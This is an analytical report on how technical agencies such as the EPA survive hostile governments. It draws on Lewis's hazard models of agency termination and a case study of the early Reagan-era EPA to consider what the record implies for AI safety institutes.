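# How technical agencies survive hostile governments, and what the record predicts for AI safety institutions

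## What does it mean for a technical agency to survive?

A technical agency is a public body whose main work is expert measurement, assessment, research or safety regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency is one, and so was the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on scientific questions until Congress closed it in 1995. Many such agencies outlast the politicians who founded them and end up answering to a government that wants less of what they do. It is often hard to say whether an agency has survived this, because it can keep its name, headquarters and legal status while its work stops, or formally cease to exist while the same people carry on the same work under another name.

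Since 2023 several governments have founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and develop the testing methods. The British and American institutes began without a statute of their own. In 2025 both dropped "safety" from their names, becoming the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Whether they have survived depends on how one defines survival.

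Whether an agency survived can depend on whether we count the organization or its work, as three science agencies in the US Interior Department show. In 1994 Republicans campaigned on a promise to cut government, and they named the Bureau of Mines, the National Biological Service and the US Geological Survey as targets. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) recounts that they won a majority and in 1995 eliminated the Bureau of Mines, along with its personnel and most of its functions. The National Biological Service also ceased to exist as a separate agency, but most of its people and functions moved to the Geological Survey, which had operated since 1879 and continued to do so. Two of the three organizations therefore ended, but only the Bureau of Mines lost most of its work.

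### Four things that can survive

A hostile government can take away a technical agency's legal existence, its money and staff, its function, or its freedom to report unwelcome findings, while leaving the other three more or less intact.

Legal existence is the easiest sign of survival to check and the least informative. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, took control of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator of lenders, closed its headquarters and ordered all work to stop. Congress had not changed the law that established the bureau. This condition, in which an agency still exists in law but lacks the money, staff or authority it needs to work, is called hollowing out. *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2025) describes the episode and several others like it.

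Money and staff are a better guide to whether an agency has survived, though headcount can mislead. Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, splits a president's power over policy into control, meaning the ability to set an agency's agenda and direct its people, and capacity, meaning a well-managed team with experience in the subject and in policymaking. An agency that replaces a hundred experienced engineers with a hundred newcomers has the same headcount but much less capacity. Bednar's scheme also implies that a president who guts an agency loses capacity he might have used. That loss is a deterrent only if he wants the agency to do different work rather than none.

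Function means the work itself, whoever does it. In 1995, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and road haulage, and created a Surface Transportation Board inside the Department of Transportation to carry out the remaining functions. Lewis notes that politicians often create and end agencies but rarely end the work those agencies do. Moving that work may still lead to different decisions, because, as he points out, an agency's location, its number of political appointees and its closeness to the White House all affect policy.

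Freedom to report unwelcome findings is the hardest part of survival to observe. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which forecast farm prices for the US Department of Agriculture, had angered members of Congress with its cotton price predictions and Southern conservatives with a community survey in Mississippi that touched on race. The conservative Farm Bureau Federation had opposed it all along. When the Eisenhower administration came in, Agriculture Secretary Ezra Taft Benson abolished the bureau and moved its functions to two other services in the department. By the test of function, the bureau's work survived. But staff in those services had just seen a bureau abolished after publishing unwelcome findings, and if they softened a forecast in response, no budget table or organisation chart would show it. Outsiders can check an agency's statute and staff numbers, but they usually need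 testimony from insiders to learn about a report that nobody wrote.

### How an American agency gets its existence and its money

*The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen 2010) follows Lewis's later work in listing four legal origins for a US federal agency: a law passed by Congress, a reorganization plan drawn up by the president under authority delegated by Congress, an executive order, and a departmental order issued by a department head. Only another act of Congress can formally abolish an agency created by law, whereas the next president or secretary can undo one created by executive or departmental order with another order. Lewis adds that statute should also help an agency survive because a statutory agency finds it easier to win supporters on the congressional committees that matter to it.

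Congress has separate committees for authorizing agencies and for funding them because it does each in a separate law. An authorization is the law that permits an agency to exist and act. It sets out the agency's duties and powers and often names a sum that Congress may spend, but it does not release any money. That takes an appropriation, which Congress must renew every year for most agencies. The two kinds of committee don't have to agree.

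An agency can therefore lose its funding while its statute remains intact, as the Bureau of Mines did. In 1995 the Republican majority in Congress denied it an appropriation, and within three months the government had dismantled it, eliminating more than 1,200 jobs. The bureau had previously survived radical change in the mining industry and the creation, in 1973, of a rival with the same safety mission. Opponents have an obvious reason to use the budget, since repealing a statute requires passing a new law through both chambers, while they can defund an agency by leaving it out of a spending bill that Congress has to pass anyway.

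Small bodies may also have no line of their own in the federal budget, as was true of 38 percent of the agencies in Lewis's sample. The money for such a body sits inside a larger account, and the officials who run that account can often cut the body's share without a vote.

### The means of retrenchment

Retrenchment is a deliberate reduction of an agency's money, staff, powers or activity by a government that wants it to do less. It differs from an ordinary change of policy, such as repealing a rule, which in the US usually means public notice, a chance for comment and review by a court. The president can instead leave the rules alone and weaken the agency's ability to carry them out, which Freeman and Jacobs call "structural deregulation" in their 2021 article of that name. Most of this happens out of public view and with little involvement from the courts.

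Budget cuts are the most familiar way to weaken an agency, and they normally go through the legislature. A president may also try to withhold money that Congress has already appropriated, as Richard Nixon did. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974 to prevent this, although *Structural Deregulation* describes the act as a weak barrier in practice.

Governments can lay off staff, or they can get them to leave more quietly by reassigning specialists to unrelated posts, moving an office to another city, or paying people to resign. In early 2025 the Trump administration moved environmental lawyers in the Justice Department to immigration work and sent a resignation offer to some two million civil servants. These quieter methods may well do more harm per departure than layoffs, since the first to leave are presumably those with good offers elsewhere.

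A president can appoint an opponent of an agency's purpose to lead it, or get a similar effect by appointing nobody. When Donald Trump dismissed members of the National Labor Relations Board and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 2025, the two bodies still had their staff and budgets but lost the quorum they needed for most formal decisions.

Reorganisation alters an agency's internal structure or reporting lines, and transfer moves all or part of it into another body. Both can be done for innocent reasons, but they can also leave an agency several layers below anyone with the power to defend it, or split its work among offices with other priorities, as Benson did with the agricultural economists. The last means, abolition, requires an act of Congress for a statutory agency, so a president who cannot get one has reason to fall back on the others. In Freeman and Jacobs's reading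 of the early 2025 plans for the Department of Education, the administration could not close the department alone, so it set about hollowing it out.

Freeman and Jacobs call these methods "dangerous". They don't object to deregulation or smaller agencies as such, and they add that a president of either party could use the methods, though Republicans have used them more.

### When scholars call an agency dead

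To measure how often agencies end, researchers first have to define an ending, and they have not agreed on a definition. Herbert Kaufman, whose 1976 book opened the subject, looked for "uninterruptedly maintained organizational boundaries". On his view, an organisation survives until the boundary between its members and everyone else disappears, even if its name and mission change completely.

Lewis's rule declares death more readily. He worked from the official *United States Government Manual*, which lists terminated agencies in an appendix, and he removed from that list the agencies that had merely changed their names or had moved whole into a larger body. Those count as survivors. What remains is either an agency that the government eliminated along with all its functions, or one that underwent a change of name, a change of location and a change of function together. In the latter case,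 he reasons, the organisation has lost its identity even if its staff and some of its tasks persist. (His appendix, when it turns to recognising a new agency, asks only for a new name and different functions, so the weight he gives to location is not entirely clear.)

Researchers disagree about whether the US National Archives survived a reorganisation in 1949. That year the independent National Archives Establishment became the National Archives and Records Service, part of the General Services Administration, and took on new responsibilities for federal records. Lewis codes the Service as a new agency. Boin and colleagues object that it kept the same leader, Wayne Grover, the same building and the same staff, and they treat the Archives as one organisation that has lasted since 1934. They count an organisation as new only if it has a new name, a different organisation chart and new leadership.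 Had they applied Lewis's criteria, they say, their data would have shown one more birth and one more death.

*Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) compares twelve studies and finds that Greasley and Hanretty, who worked on British agencies, go further than Lewis and treat even a new name as the end of the old organisation. The review traces the disagreement to what each scholar wants to explain. Those interested in political control want to catch every intervention by a minister or president, so they record a renaming as an event, while those interested in how institutions adapt see it as something the organisation survived.

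The definition of survival changes the count considerably. Lewis found that 251 of 426 US agencies created after 1945, or 59 percent, had ended by the close of 1997. Kaufman had found only 27 terminations between 1923 and 1973, which Boin and colleagues put at 15 percent of the agencies that existed in 1923. Definitions explain only part of this gap. Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed any that were created and ended between those dates. He also admitted that his selection favoured continuity.

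Across the twelve studies, the share of organisations that ended runs from 37 to 75 percent. The highest figure comes from Boin and colleagues, even though they use one of the strictest definitions of an agency's death. They followed 63 bodies from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, many of them emergency creations, for about seventy years. Annual rates are a fairer comparison, and they are mostly lower in studies with stricter definitions: 0.4 percent in the strictest, 1.2 in Lewis's and 3.1 in the loosest. One study with a fairly strict definition still reports 2.3, so the kind of agency and the period matter too. Kuipers and colleagues conclude that the results cannot simply be pooled. They would rather stop describing agencies as living or dying and record each "transition" separately, whether it is a new name, a new parent department, a merger, a split or an abolition.

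Both AI institutes ended in 2025 by Greasley and Hanretty's rule. But by Lewis's rule, a new name alone doesn't determine whether they survived. The answer depends on whether their work also changed.

### Survival is not merit

These definitions don't cover whether an agency deserved to last, and some agencies outlive their purpose. Boin and colleagues mention the Steamboat Inspection Service, the Fixed Nitrogen Research Laboratory, and the Federal Helium Reserve, which Congress set up in the 1920s to supply airships and did not eliminate until 1995. Few people would call eliminating the reserve an attack on expertise.

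Other cuts rest on the argument that an agency's work did harm. DeMuth (2020), in *Presidential Reform of the Regulatory State*, describes a reform movement that grew up in public policy schools and think tanks in the 1970s and wanted to abolish controls on prices and market entry in industries that could support competition. The Interstate Commerce Commission was a leading example of an agency that ran such controls. For critics on this side, an agency's durability is itself a problem. *Are Government Organization Immortal?*, a review of Kaufman's book in the libertarian magazine Reason, found "scant comfort" in it for citizens who wanted a smaller federal bureaucracy. Boin and colleagues, who are not campaigners, make a related point that if founders could design an agency no later legislature could close, its staff would lose a strong reason to adapt or to serve the public well.

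Those arguments are serious, and they apply to technical agencies as much as to any others. But judgments about whether a particular agency has failed tend to follow party lines. Lewis's example is the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender that Congress investigated in 1950 and 1951. Both parties agreed that outsiders had improperly influenced its loans. The Democrats, who held the White House, wanted to put it under a single administrator and require that every loan serve the public interest. The Republicans called it part of an "influence racket" and wanted to abolish it.

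## How often are US agencies abolished, and what raises the risk?

Political scientists long assumed that federal agencies almost never end. Anthony Downs argued in a 1967 book on bureaucracy that older bureaus are less likely to die, and Theodore Lowi argued that an agency's resources favour its survival once it exists. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman 1976), one of the first serious counts, found 27 terminations in fifty years, which seemed to support this view.

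The 27 agencies that ended are only about 6 percent of all 421 in Kaufman's study. That figure is misleading, since agencies he included because they existed in 1973 could not have ended earlier. The 15 percent usually quoted is the rate for the 1923 group alone, as Lewis (2004) notes in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, and even that leaves out short-lived agencies created after 1923 and gone by 1973. Kaufman also studied only the executive departments, where agencies may be safer than outside them. He suspected that "oscillations of power" put agencies at risk, but he did not test this.

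Lewis designed his 2002 study to avoid these problems, by following agencies year by year from their creation, whether or not they were still there at the end. (His article gives the share that ended as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a short notice of the article.)

The Office of Technology Assessment, for example, supplies 23 observations, one for each year from its creation in 1972 to its end in 1995. The whole set has 6,550 such agency-years, so on average an agency had roughly a 3.8 percent chance of ending in any one year. Kuipers and colleagues report a much lower figure for the same study, 1.2 percent a year. That matches the result of dividing the 62 percent of agencies that ended by 52 years, which treats all 426 agencies as if they had existed since 1946. Most were created later, so 3.8 percent is the better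 estimate.

### What a hazard rate measures

An agency's hazard rate is the chance that it ends in a particular year if it has lasted until then. Suppose a government creates 100 agencies at once, and ten end in the first year and nine in the second. The hazard rate is 10 percent in both years, because only 90 agencies were left at the start of the second.

Yearly hazards have two advantages over a count of surviving agencies. First, a hazard model can account for changes in an agency's circumstances, such as eight years under presidents who like it and four under one who doesn't. Second, it can handle agencies that were still running when Lewis stopped counting at the end of 1997. For an agency that began in 1990, we know only that it lasted at least seven years. Statisticians call such a case right-censored. Leaving these agencies out, or treating them as if they had ended in 1997, would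 make agencies look shorter-lived than they are. A hazard model uses each survivor's data only for the years on record.

The method assumes that every agency will eventually end, which may be false. Lewis tested how much this matters by treating the surviving agencies as if they had lasted another 10, 30, 50 or 100 years. The estimated effects of an agency's fixed traits, such as its legal origin, became smaller but stayed statistically significant.

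He used a Cox model, which is also common in medical research on how long patients live. It splits the hazard into two parts:

hazard at age t = baseline hazard at age t × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The baseline is the part of the risk that depends only on age. Each x is a fact about the agency or the year, usually coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, and each b is the weight of that fact. The method is useful because a researcher can estimate the weights without knowing the baseline. For each age at which some agency ended, the researcher compares that agency with all the others that had reached the same age. The researcher then picks the weights that make the actual pattern of endings most likely.

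The exponential of a weight is the factor by which a yes answer multiplies the hazard. A weight of 0.25 gives exp(0.25) = 1.28, so the hazard is 28 percent higher. A weight of zero leaves the hazard unchanged, and a negative weight lowers it.

### Unfriendly presidents, unified government and war

These are the main weights from the simpler of the two models in Lewis's 2002 article, with the multiples they imply:

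| Condition | Weight | Hazard multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| President from a different party than at the agency's creation | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| House majority from a different party than at creation | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| Same party holds the presidency and Congress | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Republican president | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| War | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| Agency designed to be temporary | 1.30 | 3.7 |
| Agency created by statute | −0.73 | 0.5 |

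An unfriendly president raises an agency's hazard of abolition by about 67 percent, unified government roughly doubles it, and creation by statute roughly halves it. As a proxy for hostility, Lewis counted a president as unfriendly if the president's party differed from that of the president under whom the agency began, which was true in about 46 percent of agency-years. He reasoned that people who lost the fight over creating an agency remain opposed to it and fight it again when they win office.

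Unified government matters because opponents usually need both Congress and the presidency to abolish an agency, and when the parties share power, the agency's defenders probably hold one of them. A change of House majority alone raised the risk much less, and its estimated effect becomes slightly negative once Lewis adds a term for a complete swing from unified control by one party to unified control by the other.

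Most of the danger comes from that complete swing. Lewis puts the combined increase in the hazard at 236 percent in one passage, and at over 260 percent for the first year of a new administration in another. He seems to have added the separate percentages, but effects in a Cox model multiply. Multiplying the effects in his second model gives a hazard about 4.9 times as high. He also estimates that agencies facing such a swing are about 20 percent less likely to survive ten years and 25 percent less likely to survive thirty.

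Party is a crude measure of what politicians want, so Lewis repeated the analysis with numerical scores of their ideology. The hazard of abolition was 46 percent higher when presidential ideology had changed a lot since the agency's creation (one standard deviation above the average change) than when it had changed little (one standard deviation below). On the same kind of comparison, the hazard was 38 percent higher when the president and House agreed more closely, but only 4 percent higher after a larger shift in the House alone.

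Both parties close agencies, though they choose different ones. Bill Clinton's administration oversaw the end of the Rural Development Administration, the Federal Grain Inspection Service and the Agricultural Stabilization and Conservation Service, and tried to merge the banking regulators. Many terminations have little to do with hostility. Lewis, for example, attributes the large effect of war on terminations to presidents moving agencies and functions around to mobilise.

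### A worked example

Take an agency that a department head creates by order under a Democratic president, while Republicans control the House. A Republican president then takes office with Republican majorities in both chambers. (The United States went through this sequence between 2023 and 2025.) The House majority belongs to the same party as at the agency's creation, so that term stays at zero. The president is now unfriendly, which adds 0.52, and government is now unified, which adds 0.67:

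exp(0.52 + 0.67) = exp(1.19) ≈ 3.3

The agency's hazard is about 3.3 times what it was before the election. Now compare it with an agency of the same age that Congress created by statute and that still enjoys the earlier political conditions. The difference in legal origin adds another 0.73:

exp(0.52 + 0.67 + 0.73) = exp(1.92) ≈ 6.8

These calculations leave out the weight of 0.38 that Lewis found for any Republican president, whoever created the agency. Including it raises the two multiples to about 4.8 and 10 when a Republican replaces a Democrat, and lowers them to about 2.2 and 4.7 when a Democrat replaces a Republican. But that weight varies between studies. Lewis found it close to zero in his 2004 article, which had more controls for an agency's design, and a third study of nearly the same agencies, described below, found it almost twice as large. The figures of 3.3 and 6.8, which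 measure the effect of a change in party control with the president's own party held constant, are more dependable.

Both multiples are still rough. If we assume, as a simplification, that the errors in the three weights are independent, the 95 percent range is about 2 to 5 for the first and about 4 to 12 for the second.

Both multiples are hazard ratios, which compare two risks but don't give the chance that the agency ends. The Cox model doesn't estimate the baseline risk, so the next table uses invented baselines to show how much they matter. Each row assumes a different yearly pre-election risk for the agency created by order, and the other columns give the resulting chance of ending within four years.

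| Assumed yearly risk | Statutory agency, before the election | Agency created by order, before the election | Agency created by order, after the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 13% |
| 4% | 7% | 15% | 43% |
| 10% | 18% | 34% | 80% |

The middle row is close to the average risk in Lewis's data. With a 1 percent baseline, the agency would very probably outlast the hostile president's term despite its 3.3-fold hazard. The gap between the statutory agency and the agency created by order narrows as the baseline rises, from about 6.5 times in the top row to about 4.5 times in the bottom row, because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent.

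### Whether age protects an agency

If Downs was right, an agency is in most danger when it is new and grows safer every year. Theories of deliberate design suggest that the risk starts low, because founders build in protections and the coalition that passed the law is still in office, and then rises as that coalition breaks up.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed a third pattern, in which the risk of abolition rises and then falls. In their model, a politician creates an agency without knowing how good it will be and learns only from occasional bad news, when the agency bungles a task or acts against her wishes. She keeps a running total of the resulting losses and compares it with the losses she would expect from an average agency by then. Closing the agency also brings a loss and is practically irreversible, so she waits until the total somewhat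 exceeds that loss, in case the bad news was just bad luck. A new agency has had no time to accumulate failures, so its risk starts near zero. The risk rises as failures accumulate at bad agencies, then falls because the agencies that remain are mostly good. Some agencies never accumulate enough losses to be closed.

They tested this on Lewis's data. After they removed the temporary agencies and made a few corrections, 398 agencies remained, of which 227 had ended. The hazard did rise and then fall, peaking in the raw data about five years after creation.

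The age at which the risk peaks is uncertain. In the article's separate estimates for each year of age, the risk in the fifth year was indistinguishable from the risk in the second, and only just distinguishable from the risk in the first, at the loose 10 percent level. Its smoothed models put the peak somewhere between five and twelve years, and the abstract gives five while the conclusion gives twelve. It seems safe to say that agencies are most at risk in their first dozen years, which is partly what Downs claimed. The evidence that brand-new agencies are briefly safer is weaker.

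Elections could also produce a hump of this shape, because it takes a few years for an agency's opponents to win power. Carpenter and Lewis controlled for changes of party and still found the hump. They lacked the yearly cost data to test another explanation, that agencies are cheap to run at first and draw attention only when their costs rise.

The data also separate the kinds of executive action. Statutory agencies had about a third of the hazard of agencies created by executive order, and agencies created by a department head's order had about two thirds. Agencies created by departmental order therefore appear to be safer than those created by executive order, but they still have about twice the hazard of statutory agencies.

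### Deficits and the cost of closing an agency

Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to be closed when budget deficits were larger, even though politicians commonly justify closures as a way to save money. A budget balance $102 billion better (one standard deviation, in 1995 dollars) was associated with a roughly 50 percent higher hazard of closure.

Their explanation is that closing an agency costs money in the short run. The government has to pay severance and relocate staff, and it may have to buy off legislators with spending elsewhere. The work usually continues in another agency. When Republicans tried to abolish the Department of Energy in 1996, Secretary Hazel O'Leary told Congress that most of its programmes would continue anyway. She cited a Congressional Budget Office study of an earlier Reagan administration proposal, which estimated savings of $3.5 million,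 all from eliminating the secretary's office and its staff.

The finding about deficits is fragile, however. In surplus years Congress may create large new agencies that absorb several small ones, which would look like a wave of closures. When Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of new agencies each year, the effect of the budget shrank and lost statistical significance in the Cox model, though it stayed significant or nearly so in their other models. At most, the result counts against the idea that a deficit alone endangers agencies. It doesn't cover budget cuts short of closure, which save money immediately and which a government in deficit may well prefer.

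They estimated that unified government raises the hazard of abolition by over 60 percent, somewhat less than the doubling in Lewis's 2002 article. The estimate is no longer statistically significant when they replace party labels with ideology scores. The estimated effect of an unfriendly president is about the same in all three studies, with weights between 0.48 and 0.52.

### Design features that go with a long life

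Besides establishing an agency by law, Congress can give it features that reduce a president's control. In his 2004 article, Lewis examined whether agencies with such features last longer. He estimated each agency's chance of surviving fifty years, holding its other characteristics at their averages.

The largest effect he illustrates with percentages is for agencies that avoid White House budget review. The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, normally reviews each agency's request and can change it before Congress sees it. Some 39 agencies in the data (9 percent) avoid this review because they belong to the legislative or judicial branch, are government corporations, or are exempt by statute. These agencies had an estimated chance of nearly 60 percent of surviving fifty years, compared with 20 percent for the rest.

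Agencies created by statute were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to reach fifty years. A requirement that appointees come from more than one party more than doubled the chance of lasting that long, though only 23 agencies had one. Fixed terms for an agency's leaders had a smaller effect, with a 35 percent chance for agencies that had them and 25 percent for those that didn't, and the evidence for this effect is the weakest of the three.

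An agency's function and leadership structure also affect its survival. Regulators had a 48 percent chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 25 percent for other agencies. With protections such as fixed terms and party-balance rules held constant, agencies led by a single administrator were about three times as likely to last fifty years as those led by commissions, perhaps because commissions are seen as slow and make easy targets. But commissions that had both of these protections were substantially more durable than other agencies.

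Lewis thinks these features work mainly by changing what an agency does. When a president can't easily redirect an agency, it produces policy that a moderate member of Congress can accept, so Congress has little reason to close it. He notes that fixed terms and party balance don't make closure legally harder, so if they lengthen an agency's life, they must do so in some other way. The argument is good, but he had no measure of agencies' policies, and he acknowledges that he assumes the link between insulation and moderate policy rather than showing it.

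Lewis's data run from 1946 to 1997, so only agencies created in about the first two years could have been observed for fifty years. The fifty-year percentages therefore depend almost entirely on the curve he fitted, and the ranking of the features is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Insulation from the president does not protect an agency from Congress. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which was on Lewis's list of agencies exempt from White House budget review because it belonged to the legislative branch.

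### What the estimates leave out

Lewis left out advisory commissions, offices too small to appear in the *United States Government Manual*, and bodies that mainly do education or research, such as the National Institute of Mental Health and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Some of these closely resemble the technical agencies this report covers. His figures are least reliable for small research offices inside departments. He expected small agencies to be easier to close, but his measure of size, whether an agency has its own line in the budget, had no clear effect.

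Lewis's data also end in 1997 and cover only the United States. Other studies have examined the survival of British agencies. Lewis did not test whether an agency lowers its risk by changing its mission, but other researchers have since tested this.

Some of the endings Lewis counted were meant to strengthen an agency's work. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it closed four narcotics agencies, and people who wanted tougher enforcement were pleased. Lewis concedes that he cannot separate such cases from hostile ones. He also doubts that the two can be clearly distinguished, since people who wanted less enforcement presumably saw the same event differently. The average hazard of 3.8 percent a year therefore overstates the risk of being shut down by opponents.

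Ignoring hollowing out has the opposite effect, because a hollowed-out agency still counts as alive. Carpenter and Lewis defend the omission by arguing that hollowing out is rare, that deep budget cuts often come shortly before formal closure, and that hollowing out and closure would look much alike in their model. This was reasonable in 2004, although they give no count to show that hollowing out was rare. It is harder to justify after what happened to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2025. If presidents hollow out statutory agencies because they can't abolish them, then those agencies' halved hazard is partly due to the data not recording this form of attack.

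The most serious gap is that the analysis doesn't directly control for the strength of an agency's supporters. Lewis writes that he would ideally have controlled for the strength of its clientele, but he had no measure of that and used the type of work the agency does instead. Carpenter and Lewis explain that nobody had such a measure because a researcher would need to assess interest-group support for each agency in each year, which means more than 6,500 judgments. An agency with strong supporters in Congress and industry is more likely to get a statute, and those supporters would also defend it without one. Some of the protection attributed to statutes may therefore come from these supporters, and a statute won with little support could protect an agency much less than the estimate implies.

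## How did the Environmental Protection Agency come through the early Reagan years?

Between 1981 and 1983 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lost about a sixth of its staff and finally its leadership, and the number of new enforcement cases fell by more than half. None of this would show up in a count of agency endings, because nobody abolished, renamed or moved the agency. Lewis's party measure would even class Ronald Reagan as a friendly president, because Richard Nixon, a fellow Republican, created the agency in 1970. Democrats held the House of Representatives, so government was divided. By 1987 the agency had more staff than before Reagan took office.

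The EPA sets limits on pollution of air, water and land, and takes polluters to court. Nixon assembled it from parts of five agencies by a reorganisation plan, so it has no founding statute, but its duties come from laws that Congress passed with support from both parties. They include the Clean Air Act of 1970, the Clean Water Act of 1972 and the Superfund law of 1980, which set up a $1.6 billion fund to clean up hazardous waste sites.

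### The case for a smaller agency

Reagan's case against regulation was mainly about cost. In a February 1981 speech quoted in Marketplace's *What happened when an industry-friendly EPA leader in the ’80s went too far* (2017), he said that regulations of every kind added $100 billion or more to what Americans paid. He also believed the country had its pollution under control. According to The New Republic, Anne Gorsuch, whom he chose to run the EPA, accused the agency of "bean counting", meaning that it judged itself by the number of rules and cases it produced instead of by their results. She thought the states could do more with less money if Washington gave them more freedom.

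Parts of this argument were sound. In *The Environmental Protection Agency*, a 1983 analysis of the agency's finances for the Congressional Budget Office, Thomasian, Rubin and Hoffman found that 34 states and one territory already issued their own water pollution permits, and that states were responsible for about 52,000 of the 66,000 existing permits. They concluded that the water budget was shrinking mostly because the EPA had nearly finished its work on discharge standards.

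William Ruckelshaus, who ran the agency from 1970 to 1973, also had doubts about the laws. In the EPA oral history interview *William D. Ruckelshaus*, he argues that strict standards and deadlines worked for cars because a few manufacturers controlled the source of the pollution. Congress then applied the same formula to factories, farms and sewage plants, where he thought it often made no sense.

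The weak point in the argument was money for the states. Federal grants paid for about 45 percent of state air and water programmes and 69 percent of state hazardous waste programmes. The administration's 1984 budget request would have left these grants about 44 percent below their 1981 level after inflation. In 1982, few states had told the National Governors Association that they could make up the loss.

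### Gorsuch takes over

The cuts began before the agency had a new administrator. Sellers, Dillon and colleagues (2017), in *The EPA Under Siege*, describe how an acting head went along with the White House budget director, David Stockman, who wanted to take about $1 billion out of the 1981 budget. Some 97 percent of that came from grants to cities for sewage treatment. In February 1981 Reagan also signed Executive Order 12291, which required a comparison of costs and benefits for every major new rule and put the White House budget office in charge of checking it. (Sellers and colleagues rely heavily on interviews with agency staff, and they wrote in 2017 partly to help people resist new cuts, so their account leans towards the staff's view.)

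Gorsuch was a 38-year-old telephone company lawyer who had served two terms in the Colorado legislature. She reportedly won the post in part by answering encouragingly when Stockman asked whether the EPA could shrink by half. The Senate confirmed her easily, and she took office on 20 May 1981. In her first speech to the staff she promised to do more with less, and to "do it with fewer of you".

Many of the other appointees came from companies the agency regulated. Rita Lavelle, who ran Superfund, had done public relations for the manufacturer Aerojet General, and the general counsel, Robert Perry, had been a lawyer for Exxon.

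Six weeks after she arrived, Gorsuch broke up the Office of Enforcement and divided its lawyers, technical experts and policy staff among the six offices that ran the separate pollution programmes, so people who had built cases together now reported to different managers. Employees called it Black Friday. One of them told Sellers and colleagues that the aim was to "neutralize" the strongest environmental staff. This recollection doesn't prove motive, but congressional hearings later revealed that senior officials kept "hit lists" of career employees.

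Enforcement then fell sharply. In Gorsuch's first year the regional offices sent 79 percent fewer new civil cases to headquarters than in the year before, and the EPA referred 69 percent fewer to the Justice Department. Gorsuch didn't want enforcement judged by case counts, but other evidence suggests that she was also excusing firms from the law. She told Thriftway, a refiner in New Mexico, that the agency would not penalise it for breaking limits on lead in gasoline, which were still in force, because the rules would soon change. Jonathan Lash, who wrote a book about the period, told Marketplace that managers explicitly warned staff that each case they brought would count against them.

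She had less success changing the laws themselves. In June 1981 someone leaked her draft revision of the Clean Air Act to Henry Waxman, the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for it. He called it "a blueprint for the destruction of our clean air laws", and the proposal stalled.

### How large the cuts were

Accounts put the cut to EPA's budget at 21 percent, about a quarter, or 27 percent, mostly because they count different things. EPA's own table of enacted budgets shows a fall of 21 percent, from $4.669 billion in fiscal year 1980 to $3.689 billion in 1983. Sellers and colleagues calculate that the cut was 35.5 percent after inflation. The Rockefeller Institute (2021) gives 27 percent for the same years, but for the operating budget. If it uses that term as the Congressional Budget Office does, the figure leaves out Superfund and the sewage grants. The New Republic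 and Marketplace both report a cut of about a quarter without giving base years, and their figure could be a rounding of either 21 or 27 percent.

The choice of base year makes a bigger difference. Most of the fall in the total came from the cut in fiscal 1981 sewage grants that Stockman obtained before Gorsuch took office. The total rose by 22 percent from 1981 to 1983, so her defenders could fairly say that the EPA's budget grew under her. But nearly two thirds of that total was money for building sewage plants, which did nothing for the agency's own capacity. Funding for the four main programmes (air, water, hazardous waste and toxic substances) fell by 30 percent after inflation over the same two years, according to Thomasian and colleagues.

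| What is counted | Fiscal years | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget, before inflation | 1980 to 1983 | −21% |
| Total budget, after inflation | 1980 to 1983 | −35.5% |
| Total budget, before inflation | 1981 to 1983 | +22% |
| Operating budget | 1980 to 1983 | −27% |
| Four main programmes, after inflation | 1981 to 1983 | −30% |
| All staff | 1980 to 1983 | −17% |
| Permanent full-time staff, four main programmes | 1981 to 1983 | −23% |

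Estimates of the staff cut vary too. By the agency's table, the cut was 17 percent, from 13,078 people to 10,832. The New Republic put it at nearly 20 percent, and Sellers and colleagues put it at 26 percent. The 26 percent figure may come from a narrower count like the one in the last row.

The administration had wanted deeper cuts. For 1982 Gorsuch proposed cutting the budget by about 28 percent, staff by 30 percent and research funding by 40 percent, and the White House budget office asked for cuts nearly twice as large.

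### Superfund and the contempt vote

In 1982 two House Democrats, John Dingell and Elliott Levitas, began investigating why Superfund was cleaning up so few sites. Two senior officials told Levitas's subcommittee that the country had between 14,000 and 20,000 hazardous waste sites, and that the agency would not finish even the 418 on its priority list by the end of the century. The committees also suspected favouritism. In Indiana the EPA had let a company pay a third of the cost of cleaning up a site's surface and then granted it immunity for the waste underneath. Documents leaked to Congress suggested that officials had delayed one California clean-up partly to deny a success to the state's Democratic governor, Jerry Brown, who was running for the Senate.

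When the committees subpoenaed the files, Gorsuch refused to hand them over. She was acting on Reagan's orders, and the Justice Department had advised him to claim executive privilege, a president's right to keep some internal papers from Congress. In December 1982 the House cited her for contempt by 259 votes to 105, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Gorsuch Contempt of Congress Citation* (1982).

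The administration's support for Gorsuch then weakened. In February, The Christian Science Monitor's *US plans no prosecution of EPA head in contempt* (1983) reported that the Justice Department would not prosecute her for contempt. The same week, the White House fired Lavelle, who later went to prison for lying to Congress. But the department also told Gorsuch that it could no longer represent her before the committees, because the FBI was investigating the agency. She resigned on 9 March 1983. Time's *An Exit of Necessity, with Dignity* reported that the White House agreed that day to give Congress free access to the files she had withheld.

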